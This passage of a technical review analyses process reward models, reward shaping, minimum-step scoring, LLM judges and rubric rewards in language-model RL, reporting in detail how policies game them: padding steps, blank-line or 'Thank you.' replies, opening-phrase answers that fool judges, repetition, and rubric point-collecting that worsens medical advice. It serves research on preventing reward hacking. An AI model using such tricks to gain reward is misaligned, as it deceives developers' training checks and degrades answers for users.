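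The theorem is also useful only if there is another reward worth protecting. A learned reward in this form adds up to a constant, so on a task without a correctness check the policy has nothing to optimise.

### The incentive that Delta leaves

Delta resembles a difference of potentials, but it subtracts the score of the next step, which the policy has not yet written. Potential-based shaping shifts the return from a step by an amount fixed before that step, whereas Delta shifts it by α times the step's own score. In Gao and colleagues' formula, a non-final step with score r has a return of α · r + C, and a final step has a return of only C.

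Suppose a policy can finish now, with a probability p of being correct, or write another step first, which changes that probability to p′. Finishing returns p on average and continuing returns α · r + p′, so the update favours continuing whenever

α · r > p − p′

With Gao and colleagues' weights, α is 0.2. Adding a step that scores 0.9 therefore raises the expected reward even if it lowers the chance of success by almost 18 percentage points. A filler step that doesn't lower the chance of success raises the expected reward whenever its score is positive, and the same is true of each filler step after it. Only the KL penalty and the risk of running out of space before giving an answer discourage adding more steps.

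The limit on Delta's total for a whole solution does not remove this incentive. Delta deducts the score of step k + 1 from the reward for step k, so PPO's update for step k + 1 never includes the deduction. Gao and colleagues' runs still stayed stable, so the incentive does not always lead to a collapse.

Applying Clip first removes the gain from filler but adds Clip's incentive to write fewer steps. With a threshold of 0.8, a hard step that scores 0.5 reduces the reward by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the policy earns more by skipping the step unless it raises the chance of success by more than six percentage points.

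To satisfy the theorem, a developer can reward each step with rₖ − rₖ₋₁, its own score minus the previous step's, and set the score after the last step to zero. The return from step k is then C − α · rₖ₋₁. Since rₖ₋₁ is already fixed when step k is chosen, that choice affects only C.

### Two corrections tested on stored solutions

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, propose two other corrections. One subtracts the solution's mean step reward from every step reward:

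F′ₜ = Fₜ − F̄

Subtracting the mean F̄ from each of a solution's N step rewards makes them sum to zero, because N times F̄ equals their original sum. For example, steps that score 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.6 have a mean of 0.6, so their adjusted rewards are 0.3, 0.2, −0.5 and 0. Since the sum is zero for a solution of any length, the return equals the success reward.

If GRPO uses one total per answer, the step rewards cancel out and training is the same as with the success reward alone. If the algorithm instead credits each step with the rewards that follow it, the step rewards do affect training, but the policy can gain from padding. Suppose ten steps score 0.7 each and the policy then writes 90 more that score 0.98 each. The mean rises to 0.952, and the last 90 steps together earn 90 × (0.98 − 0.952) = 2.52. The first ten lose the same amount, but that loss isn't counted in the eleventh step's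 credit because it comes earlier. With α = 0.2, the padding therefore adds about 0.5 to the eleventh step's credit, half the reward for a correct answer. The proof covers only the return of the whole solution, so it doesn't rule this out.

Forbes and colleagues' action-dependent rule adjusts the rewards according to whether the final answer is correct. It uses a reference value U*, the total step reward that an optimal policy collects from the current point, or zero if that total is negative. If a correct solution's step rewards add up to less than U*, the rule raises them to U*. If a wrong solution's step rewards add up to U* + 1 or more, the rule cuts them to just below U* + 1. A correct solution also earns 1 for success, so it totals at least U* + 1 and always scores higher than a wrong one. Wrong solutions with step rewards below U* + 1 keep them. This gives the policy some guidance on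 problems it cannot yet solve, but a padded wrong solution can still score higher than a short wrong one.

Forbes and colleagues applied these rules to VersaPRM, a dataset of about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects. Each line of a solution is labeled 1 or −1. For each question, they found which solutions had the highest return. A *false negative* is a correct solution that doesn't have the highest return, and a *false positive* is a wrong solution that does. The table gives percentages of all solutions.

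| Step reward | False negatives | False positives | Correct, highest | Wrong, not highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 44.8 | 3.2 | 7.4 | 44.6 |
| Delta | 0.6 | 13.5 | 51.6 | 34.2 |
| Mean subtracted | 0.0 | 0.0 | 52.2 | 47.8 |
| Action-dependent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 52.2 | 47.8 |

The 44.8 per cent overstates the threat to accuracy, because a correct solution counts as a false negative even when another correct one ranks above it. A better measure is the share of top-ranked solutions that are wrong, which is 30 per cent for the plain sum and 21 per cent for Delta. Delta has more false positives than the plain sum partly because far more of its solutions tie for first place. The zeros for the two new rules follow from the algebra. Because this was a calculation on stored data rather than a training run, it shows which solutions each reward favours but not whether a policy trained with the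 new rules would solve more problems.

### Rewarding progress

Klassen explains that the most helpful potential is the true value of each state, meaning the reward the best policy could still expect from there. In a reasoning task, that is the chance of reaching the correct answer. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) builds its step rewards from an estimate of this kind. A second policy, the *prover*, completes the solution many times from the points before and after a step. The step's reward is its progress, the change in the prover's success rate. A repeated step barely changes that rate, so it earns almost no reward.

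Progress also telescopes over a whole solution. A finished answer has a success rate of 1 or 0, so the total is C minus the prover's success rate at the prompt. With exact rates, total progress therefore adds no information beyond the success reward. Setlur and colleagues also note that if the policy in training serves as its own prover, the updates are equivalent to those from outcome rewards alone.

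Their method therefore credits a step only with its own progress, not with any later progress. The effective reward for a step is

Q(step) + α · A(step)

where Q is the policy's own chance of success after the step and A is the prover's progress on it. The prover's estimate can now decide between two steps that the policy is equally likely to complete successfully. This gives the policy new information but also takes the method outside the theorem. It still avoids Delta's incentive to postpone the answer. If the prover's success rate is 0.9, a correct final step earns 0.1, filler earns 0 and a wrong final step earns −0.9, before multiplying by α.

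A very strong prover succeeds from almost anywhere and a very weak one almost nowhere, so in both cases nearly every step has zero progress. Setlur and colleagues proved that the guaranteed improvement from an update grows with the spread of the prover's progress values across the steps the policy proposes, and shrinks when the prover and the policy rank those steps in opposite ways. A convenient prover is the policy itself with K attempts, whose success rate is 1 − (1 − Q)ᴷ. If two steps give the policy success rates of 0.1 and 0.2, four attempts widen the gap from 0.10 to 0.25, but 32 attempts shrink it to 0.03. Gao and colleagues labeled a step positive if any of eight continuations succeeded, and their labels had the same weakness on easy problems.

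Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding the raw success rate of a strong prover. The resulting policies only rephrased the question instead of solving it. A strong prover can succeed from a restated question, so restating it earned a high reward without any progress.

The main training runs used Google's Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and a verifier trained to predict the prover's success rates. Progress rewards raised accuracy on MATH by more than 6 percentage points compared with outcome rewards alone, and reached the same accuracy with about a fifth to a sixth of the training samples. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best even for the larger policy. The accuracy gain is much bigger than the roughly one point that Gao and colleagues obtained with Clip and Delta, but the starting models and algorithms differ too much to attribute the difference to the reward alone.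 The Gemma runs also capped answers at 512 tokens, which left little room for padding.

*TACO* (2026) applies the idea to models that use tools such as search. It has the model give a trial answer before and after a tool call, and rewards the change in correctness. The paper derives the reward from a potential but claims no end-to-end guarantee, because the trial answer only approximates the state's value and GRPO normalises rewards across whole answers.

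### Paying for reasoning only when the answer is correct

The execution gate of Posterior-GRPO protects the success reward in a simpler way. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, a later version of that work, give a program the reward

R = R_format + R_tests + [1 if all tests pass, otherwise 0] × R_reasoning

The format and test rewards are each 0 or 1. A reward model scores the reasoning as a whole between 0 and 1, so extra steps don't add up to a larger reward. A well-formatted program earns at least 2 if it passes and at most 1 if it fails, even if the reward model scores the reasoning wrongly.

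The gate changes the set of optimal policies because it gives some correct answers more reward than others. When success is uncertain, it can also give a less accurate approach a higher average reward if its reasoning looks better. Excluding the format reward, an approach that passes 90 per cent of the time with a reasoning score of 0.2 receives 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 on average, while one that passes 60 per cent of the time with a reasoning score of 1 receives 0.6 × 2 = 1.20.

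Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a coding model with 7 billion parameters. It averaged 50.4 per cent on several coding benchmarks before training, 54.9 after training with format and test rewards, and 58.5 after training with the gated reasoning reward as well. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the model trained with the reasoning reward also wrote 23.4 per cent fewer tokens than the one trained without it. A similar experiment on mathematics raised the average from 48.0 to 51.5, but that evidence is weaker because part of the gain comes from solving two more of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME.

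When the researchers removed the gate and added the reasoning reward unconditionally, that reward rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 training steps while performance on the coding problems stagnated. A softer gate, which multiplied the reasoning score by the share of tests passed, also did worse than the strict one. The strict gate apparently made the reward model's scores useful even though the model picked the better reasoning in only 62.6 per cent of 219 test pairs, where guessing would get half.

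The extra reward matters most when all sampled programs pass, because they all get the same success reward and only the reasoning score can separate them. Standard GRPO also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of rewards in the group, so tiny differences in reasoning score can affect the update as much as large ones. When every program fails, the gate blocks the reasoning reward and the policy learns nothing about how to solve the problem. Progress rewards can still help there, since a wrong solution may contain steps that raise the prover's success rate.

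### Why an unchanged optimum is not enough

No training run reaches the optimum, so a guarantee about the best policy doesn't cover what the policy learns before training stops. If an algorithm credits each step with the actual rewards that follow it, potential-based shaping changes how noisy the updates are but not their average. Shaping shifts that credit by −Φ(sₖ₋₁), which is the same for every possible next step, so its effects on their probabilities cancel on average.

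Suppose the policy succeeds 90 per cent of the time from some point in a solution. Without shaping, the return from that point is 1 or 0, and its average square, a rough measure of noise, is 0.90. With a potential of 0.9, the return is 0.1 or −0.9, and the average square falls to 0.09. With a badly scaled potential of 5, the average square rises to 16.9. The optimum is the same in all three cases, but the last would need far more samples to make the same progress. PPO's extra network can learn to subtract the shift that the potential adds to the return, but learning this also takes training.

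Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for algorithms that learn a value for each action, adding a potential produces the same updates as starting from different values. A poor potential is therefore like a poor initial guess, which the learner can correct only with enough experience.

Potential-based rewards may not help on a problem that the policy never solves. If GRPO compares whole-answer totals, these rewards add the same amount to every wrong answer's total. All advantages are then zero, and the policy learns nothing from the problem, even though a correct answer would still earn the most.

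## Scoring a solution by its worst step

With potential-based step rewards, the success reward still determines which answer the policy learns to give, so they cannot train a policy on problems without a known answer. A developer with few known answers needs step scores that can train the policy mostly on their own, but summing step scores encourages padding. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) replaced the sum with the minimum, so that a solution's score is the score of its worst step. They call the method PURE, for process-supervised reinforcement learning.

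When developers use a trained process reward model to pick the best of many solutions, they usually compare each solution's lowest step score, since one wrong step can spoil a whole derivation. Training on the sum of the step scores has a different goal. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) shows that when each step is either valid or invalid, maximising the sum maximises the expected number of valid steps, while maximising the product maximises the chance that all of them are valid. The minimum equals the product when every score is 0 or 1. A policy that always makes one mistake in ten steps averages nine valid steps but never writes a valid solution. A policy that gets all ten steps right half the time and all ten wrong otherwise averages five valid steps, but half its solutions are valid.

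### The return and the transform

Let r₁ to r_n be the scores of a solution's n steps, and let w be the position of the lowest. The return from step t is

Gₜ = r_w for t ≤ w

Gₜ = 0 for t > w

The steps up to and including the worst one share its score, because they led to it. Later steps receive no credit, because they cannot change the lowest score.

Cheng and colleagues implement this by reweighting the scores and leaving the rest of the training code alone:

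r*ᵢ = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ / T)

The weights add up to 1, and the lowest scores get the largest weights. As the temperature T approaches zero, the worst step keeps its whole score and every other step gets zero, so the new rewards from step t onward sum to exactly Gₜ.

Their reward model gives wrong steps negative scores. Suppose a solution has four steps and the third is wrong:

| Step | Score | Return under the sum | Return under the minimum |
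|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| 3 | −0.6 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

Under the sum, even the wrong step has a positive return because of the step after it. Ten more steps scoring 0.9 each would raise all four returns by 9 under the sum but would not change them under the minimum.

The main runs used T = 0.1, which gives the third step practically all the weight. With T = 1 it would get only 57 per cent, and the return for the whole solution would be −0.01, which would barely reflect the error. Even at T = 0.1, the transform only loosely approximates the minimum when the scores are close together. For a solution whose steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.85 and 0.95, it gives 0.85 instead of 0.8, and adding 20 steps that score 0.95 raises the result to 0.92. Some incentive to pad a clean solution therefore remains, though the return cannot exceed the highest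 step score.

Cheng and colleagues also show a nine-step solution from training, with three planning steps followed by six calculation steps, some of them wrong. Under the sum, the planning steps have returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six calculation steps have negative returns. The update therefore teaches the policy to plan more and calculate less. With the transform at T = 1, all nine returns are negative, and the first wrong step has the lowest.

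### Training with few known answers

The reward model was strong. Cheng and colleagues built it from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it on the human step labels in PRM800K. It scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution. That was one point above the best score in the benchmark's own comparison.

They trained the general model Qwen2.5-7B and two mathematics models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on about 8,000 of the harder MATH problems. Each policy trained once with process rewards only, once with the success reward only, and once with a mixture. The success reward was 1 point for a correct final answer. In the mixture, every problem had process rewards, and a random tenth, about 800 problems, also had a known answer and could earn the success reward. The algorithm, RLOO, compares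 each solution's reward with the average reward of the other seven solutions that the policy wrote for the same problem.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with the sum collapsed at step 25, with or without the 800 known answers. By step 80 the policy averaged around 30 per cent on five mathematics tests, against 39.5 before training. With the minimum and no known answers, training stayed stable until about step 270, when the process reward rose while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this exploitation in every run that used process rewards alone, although those runs had half the learning rate of the others. With the minimum and the known answers together, training remained stable for the full 500 steps.

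Both kinds of run with process rewards needed only about 30 per cent of the training steps to match the accuracy reached with the success reward on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of the MATH test. This figure excludes the human labelling of solution steps and the compute used to run a second 7-billion-parameter model on every solution.

### Three exploits by saying too little

When step scores were summed, policies learned to plan without solving. One problem asked for the value of 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, which is 12. The policy wrote seven numbered steps, such as converting cotangents to tangents and combining the results, but never substituted a number. This happened because of the credit pattern in the nine-step example, where planning gains whatever the later calculation loses. Taking the minimum removes that pattern, but if the policy happens to write a response that only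 plans, its lowest score may well be high because it contains no wrong calculation.

The second exploit, a single very long step, came from the baseline that the researchers subtracted from the rewards. An early version subtracted the other solutions' average reward per step once for every step. Suppose that average is 0.1 and two solutions both have a total process reward of 0.8. A solution with five steps then scores 0.8 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.3, and a solution with one step scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Since the software split steps at blank lines, the policy learned to stop writing blank lines, so that its whole solution counted as one step. The researchers removed the bias by computing the baseline per token and dividing by the maximum response length instead of the actual one.

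In the third exploit, the policy wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The reward model scores each step given only the question and the text up to that point, so the score cannot reflect that nothing follows. A polite phrase contains no mathematical error, so it scores highly. Runs without known answers eventually ended this way. Scoring by the minimum adds to the incentive to stop early, because each further step is another chance of a low score. If each step independently has a 95 per cent chance of scoring above some level, a ten-step solution has about a 60 per cent chance of staying above it, compared with 95 per cent for a one-step reply.

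### Repetitive answers that pass the check

Known answers protect against empty replies but can reinforce a different fault. In another run, Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the mixture with process rewards doubled, and training collapsed at step 365. Until step 360, wrong responses were longer and more repetitive than correct ones, but this did no damage. Up to then, no correct response had been highly repetitive or hit the length limit.

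At step 361, a few responses were long and repetitive but still reached the right answer, so they passed the correctness check. The update then credited every token in them, including thousands of repeated ones, with the success reward. The process reward model did not penalize the repetition either, because its training data contained no such repetition and extra copies of a high-scoring step do not lower the minimum score. Accuracy fell sharply within five gradient steps.

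Giving highly repetitive responses a success reward of 0, even when the answer was right, helped little because the detector looked for repeated strings and the policy began to repeat itself in near-synonyms. With checkpoints saved every 50 steps, as in this experiment, a developer would find a healthy model at one checkpoint and a ruined one at the next.

### How large the gain is

The abstract highlights an average of 53.3 per cent for the mixture on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, five points above the success reward. Most of that lead comes from AMC23, a test of 40 competition problems. The mixture solved 33 of them, and the success-reward policy solved 24. The table gives averages over all five tests, followed by the mixture's lead over the success reward.

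| Model | Process only | Success only | Mixture | Lead | Lead without AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 | +3.8 | +3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 | +5.0 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 | +2.7 | +3.4 |

Without AMC23, the averages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B are 46.0 and 45.3. The paper reports an average of 49.3 for that model with process rewards alone, but the five scores it lists average 48.3, the same as for the success reward. The slight advantage claimed for process rewards on this model therefore appears to come from an arithmetic error.

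*Logs of PURE*, the researchers' record of their runs, shows how unsteady AMC23 scores are. The same model trained with 80, 800 and 8,000 known answers scored 65.0, 82.5 and 72.5 on AMC23, while its average on the other four tests was 44.1, 46.0 and 45.6. The AMC23 gain peaks at 800 known answers and then shrinks, so it is more likely to be noise than a property of the mixture.

With the other two models, the mixture still leads by more than three points when AMC23 is excluded, so it probably does help. But each score comes from the best checkpoint saved during training, which a developer could not have identified without the test answers. This also means that a process-only run can be scored on a checkpoint from before it collapsed. In a temperature comparison, the mixture's scores at T = 0.1 are identical on all five tests to the main table's scores for process rewards alone, so one of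 the two sets is probably mislabelled.

Gains over the untrained model are even weaker evidence about the reward. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) cites earlier work in which Qwen2.5-Math models improved substantially under random or incorrect rewards, while Llama and OLMo models did not.

### Reruns with other reward models

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) reran PURE on the same three policies, using the original code and three random seeds per setting. They compared two 14-billion-parameter reward models, one of which was trained on the human labels in PRM800K. The other was trained on the same solutions without those labels, using a general language model's estimates of where the first error occurred.

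All three policies exploited the supervised reward model, and adding known answers for a tenth of the problems did not prevent this. Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 training steps. The policies ended up writing blank lines, which the reward model scored at about 0.65. In one run on the smallest model, training collapsed earlier with the mixture of process rewards and known answers than with process rewards alone.

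Known answers for a tenth of the problems may not be enough, given the size of the rewards. Averaged over all problems, they add at most 0.1 to the reward for solving a problem instead of leaving it blank. Suppose blank replies score 0.65 and the worst step of an honest solution averages 0.4. Leaving problems blank then gains 0.25. To cancel that gain, a policy that solves 80 per cent of its problems would need known answers for about 31 per cent of them, or a success reward about three times as large on the original tenth. The right share depends on how highly the reward model scores an empty reply, which a developer can measure before training.

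With the unsupervised reward model, both mathematics policies finished training without exploitation, using no known answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 54.3 per cent on MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, against 52.6 with the success reward. The general model still collapsed to a single harmless opening sentence. These runs show that a policy can at least complete a training run under process rewards alone without exploitation, which Cheng and colleagues had called inevitable in that setting. They also show that the choice of reward model can matter more than a small share of known answers.

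*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports a worse result for Cheng and colleagues' own reward model with another policy. Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained on the reward model's scores, without known answers. Its accuracy rose from 53.1 to 55.2 per cent by step 20, then fell to zero around step 40.

### Averages, products and other rules

Averaging the step scores also gives a bounded reward, but it lets the policy offset a weak step with strong ones. In *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) compared the average with the minimum by training on multiple-choice medical questions without known answers, using a medical process reward model and keeping all other settings the same. Accuracy rose 8.5 percentage points above the untrained model with the minimum but ended 0.9 points below it with the average, even though the average reward had climbed almost to its maximum of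 1. With the minimum, the reward levelled off at about 0.75, because the policy could raise it only by improving the weakest step.

The method also gives zero reward to any response if a program cannot extract an answer from it. This rules out responses such as "Thank you." without needing the right answer, and it probably explains part of the stability.

The product of the step scores reflects every doubtful step, whereas the minimum treats a solution with one step at 0.5 the same as a solution with five. In a blog post on PURE, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) reject the product because it cannot handle negative scores and shrinks towards zero in long solutions. Fifty steps that score 0.98 each have a product of only 0.36.

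In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) avoid the first problem by training a reward model to predict h(t), the probability that step t goes wrong given that every step before it was right. Each step's reward is log(1 − h(t)), so the rewards add up to the logarithm of the estimated probability that the whole solution is right. No step's reward can exceed zero, so padding a solution with extra steps can't raise its total. They derive the rule from potential-based shaping, but the potential isn't zero at the end of a solution, so the total is a learned score that the policy can still exploit.

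With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the success reward alone averaged 50.9 per cent on the three larger tests in the comparison. Without the success reward, and so without known answers, PURE did worse, at 47.8 per cent, and the product rule did slightly better, at 52.4 per cent. When the success reward was added, PURE averaged 54.6 per cent and the product rule 55.2 per cent, which is too close to separate the two rules on single scores.

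*SCOPE-RL* (2026) also multiplies factors, but bases them on the shares of redundant, erroneous and otherwise low-value steps. It keeps each factor above zero so that no single kind of fault can reduce the reward to zero, and it adds a mild penalty for length.

### When the minimum is the better choice

Using the minimum helps most clearly when known answers are scarce. The PURE logs show no benefit from it when all 8,000 problems have known answers. In that case, training on the sum was also stable and averaged 51.2 per cent, against 50.9 for the minimum. In Gao and colleagues' work, training on a summed reward collapsed even though they had known answers throughout. One likely reason is that their step scores were never negative, so extra steps raised the total reward.

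With enough known answers, a developer can also base most of the reward on correctness and add a small amount for step scores. *BoT-GRPO* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives each token a reward for the overall result plus a bounded score for its own position, without adding up the scores of later steps. For mathematics, the weights are 3 for a correct answer and 0.5 for the steps. On a task of writing web pages in the React framework, this method learned faster than PURE and ended with more programs that compiled.

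Using the minimum also requires a reward model that rarely gives correct steps low scores. *VeriGate* (2026) objects to any single score for a whole solution because one biased step score can distort it, and sums the scores of later steps to smooth out such errors. The minimum is especially sensitive to these errors. If a reward model wrongly gives a low score to 5 per cent of correct steps, only 36 per cent of correct 20-step solutions will contain no low score. The policy would then learn to write shorter solutions, whether or not they were better.

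Taking the minimum of the step scores cannot penalise a missing step, however accurately the reward model scores the steps that are present. Requiring an extractable answer rules out empty responses, but a bare guess in the right format still meets this requirement. To distinguish that guess from a solved problem, the developer needs either known answers or a reward model that scores the finished response for completeness.

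## Using a language model as judge where answers cannot be checked

A language model that reads a whole answer can judge whether it is complete, and on many tasks developers have no better source of reward. A problem that asks for a proof already states the conclusion, so a program that compared conclusions would accept bad proofs as well as good ones. Programs can check proofs written in formal languages, but not those in ordinary prose. Essays and advice have many good versions, so nobody can specify in advance a result that they must all match. Such tasks have no success reward. Preference reward models can score these answers, but they often reward style, and many developers now use a language-model judge instead.

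The simplest judge gets a prompt with the question, a reference answer and the policy's answer, and replies yes or no. With a rubric, the judge instead decides which of several weighted criteria the answer meets, and a program adds up their weights. Some developers also train the judge on graded answers.

### Comparing an answer with a reference

Judges are useful even in mathematics, because programs that check answers with hand-written rules can reject a correct answer written differently from the reference, such as "180 minutes" instead of "3 hours". Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three such programs on answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. More than 99 per cent of the answers they accepted were correct, but they rejected 14 per cent of the correct answers on average. They rejected a larger share of correct answers when the models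 were stronger or the questions harder.

Huang and colleagues therefore added a judge model with 1.5 billion parameters to check only the answers the program had rejected. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO using both, it reached an average of 57.3 per cent on six mathematics tests, compared with 55.0 per cent using the program alone.

They then fine-tuned the judge to verify answers. The judge now accepted 62 per cent of the correct answers that the program had rejected, up from 49 per cent, and made fewer false acceptances. Yet training a policy against it gave worse results. After about 450 iterations the reward surged, while GPT-4o's grades for the same policy fell steeply. The policy had learned to write a single character or a long stretch of gibberish. The program did not prevent this, because it passed the answers it rejected to the judge. The best checkpoint from this run averaged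 only 55.6.

Another judge, xVerify-3B, which gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, showed no sign of being exploited. The average reward it gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning makes a judge easier to manipulate. In a separate test, their original 1.5-billion-parameter judge accepted 24 per cent of answers made of empty symbols. The policy never learned to exploit this during training, but a stronger policy might have.

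### Judges that accept near-empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the same weakness when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, mostly a phrase introducing a solution, with no solution after it. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept accepting these responses even though it had reference answers to compare them with.

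The researchers then tested a dozen judges on five sets of questions, using ten responses of this sort, including a blank space, punctuation marks and opening phrases in several languages. None of the responses contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive. The table gives five judges' average false positive rates across all responses and question sets, followed by their rates in the worst single case. The last column gives each judge's agreement with people on 500 ordinary answers, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

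| Judge | Average | Worst case | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 80.6 | 95.1 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8 | 90.9 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6 | 31.0 | 0.80 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.90 |

The 72-billion-parameter judge agrees with people almost as well as GPT-4o does, but it accepts two thirds of the empty responses, a failure that testing on ordinary answers does not reveal.

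Two obvious remedies gave mixed results. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered the large Qwen judge's average to 50.9 per cent but raised the small one's to 40.4. Leaving the question out of the prompt worked much better in mathematics, where the large judge's rate on MATH fell from 78.7 to 2.8 per cent. A judge that sees the question may solve it and then grade its own solution, though Zhao and colleagues did not establish this. On open-ended questions, where the judge often needs the question, the rate fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 per cent.

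Huang and colleagues tested the same 72-billion-parameter model with other manipulated answers, some of which were also empty symbols, and report that the main types succeeded at most 1.3 per cent of the time. The most likely reason for the different results is that the prompts differed. Developers therefore have to measure false positives with the exact prompt they will use in training.

Zhao and colleagues trained Master-RM-7B, the last judge in the table, to reduce false positives. They had a model write 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary verification examples. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the ordinary examples alone cut its false positive rate from 12.6 to 1.1 per cent. Adding the fragments removed most of the remaining false positives without making the judge worse on ordinary answers. These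 results are for a fixed list of responses, but a policy in training can search for others that fool the judge.

### A rubric score, worked through

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the usual rubric reward as

R = [ Σ w · g (desired criteria) + Σ |w| · (1 − g) (undesired criteria) ] / Σ |w|

Here w is a criterion's weight, which is negative if the criterion describes something the answer should avoid. The value of g is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. The reward lies between 0 and 1.

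Suppose a parent writes that a baby has a fever, and the rubric has six criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says clearly when to seek urgent care | 5 | yes | no |
| Asks for the baby's age and temperature | 3 | yes | yes |
| Mentions fluids | 2 | no | yes |
| Mentions light clothing | 2 | no | yes |
| Lists signs of dehydration | 2 | no | yes |
| Recommends an unnecessary test | −2 | no | no |

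The absolute values of the weights add up to 16. Answer A gets 5 + 3 for the criteria it meets and 2 for avoiding the test, so its reward is 10/16, or 0.63. Answer B gets 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 11, so its reward is 11/16, or 0.69. Training would favour B, although B leaves out the most important advice.

This happens because the scores for each criterion are added together, so an answer can make up for any missed criterion by meeting enough easy ones. For example, a policy that can't identify when a fever is dangerous can still earn points by mentioning fluids.

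### More rubric points, worse advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the strongest evidence that policies learn to do this. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with GRPO for 300 steps, using a weighted sum of rubric criteria as the reward. They then measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. *Coverage* is the score on detailed criteria written for each conversation, much like those in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate criteria from physicians for whether the answer gets the main decision right, for instance whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

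Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The pattern held for all three random seeds and for Qwen3-8B. The trained policy wrote about four times as much as before training. It replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text. A language model graded both measures, so no doctor confirmed the decline. But two judges that were given no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in 66 per cent of pairs and the other in 94 per cent.

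The flaw was measurable before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers and found that naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A harmless paraphrase changed the reward by about as much as the deletion did.

To find the cause, they changed one thing at a time:

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Appropriateness | Coverage |
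|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, all or nothing | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shorter answers were hardly more appropriate, so length alone does not explain the fall. Grouping the criteria helped more. An answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. If the first two criteria in the fever rubric form one group, the three about home care another and the test a third, answer A still gets 10/16, but B drops to 8/16. An answer that mentions fluids now earns nothing for it unless it also gives the rest of the home-care advice.

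In the last row, a language model rewrote each group as one description and added a condition that voids it, such as delaying urgent care. The policy trained this way still scored far below the untrained model on appropriateness. Points from one group can still make up for points lost in another, and the trained policy's answers ran to 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. The comparison favors the untrained model a little, because it scored high on appropriateness by giving cautious answers that met few of the detailed criteria.

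In medicine, supervised fine-tuning on example answers from the same dataset was simpler than any of these rewards and did better. It raised appropriateness to 66.3 and gave about the same coverage as the best rubric reward, though it lowered accuracy on a test of hard science questions from 41.1 to 36.0 per cent. A weighted sum does not always do harm. In creative and practical writing, appropriateness rose by 16 points, and the researchers do not know why.

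### Judge errors and rubric gaps

A policy can gain undeserved points because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the rubric leaves out a necessary one. Mahmoud and colleagues separated these causes by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a panel of three frontier models checked the criteria that the training judge had newly credited, and the researchers added up the weights of those that all three models rejected.

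With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and showed no upward trend. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They marked a criterion with several parts as met when the answer satisfied only some of them, inferred claims that the answer did not make, or accepted a mention of the topic instead of the specific point.

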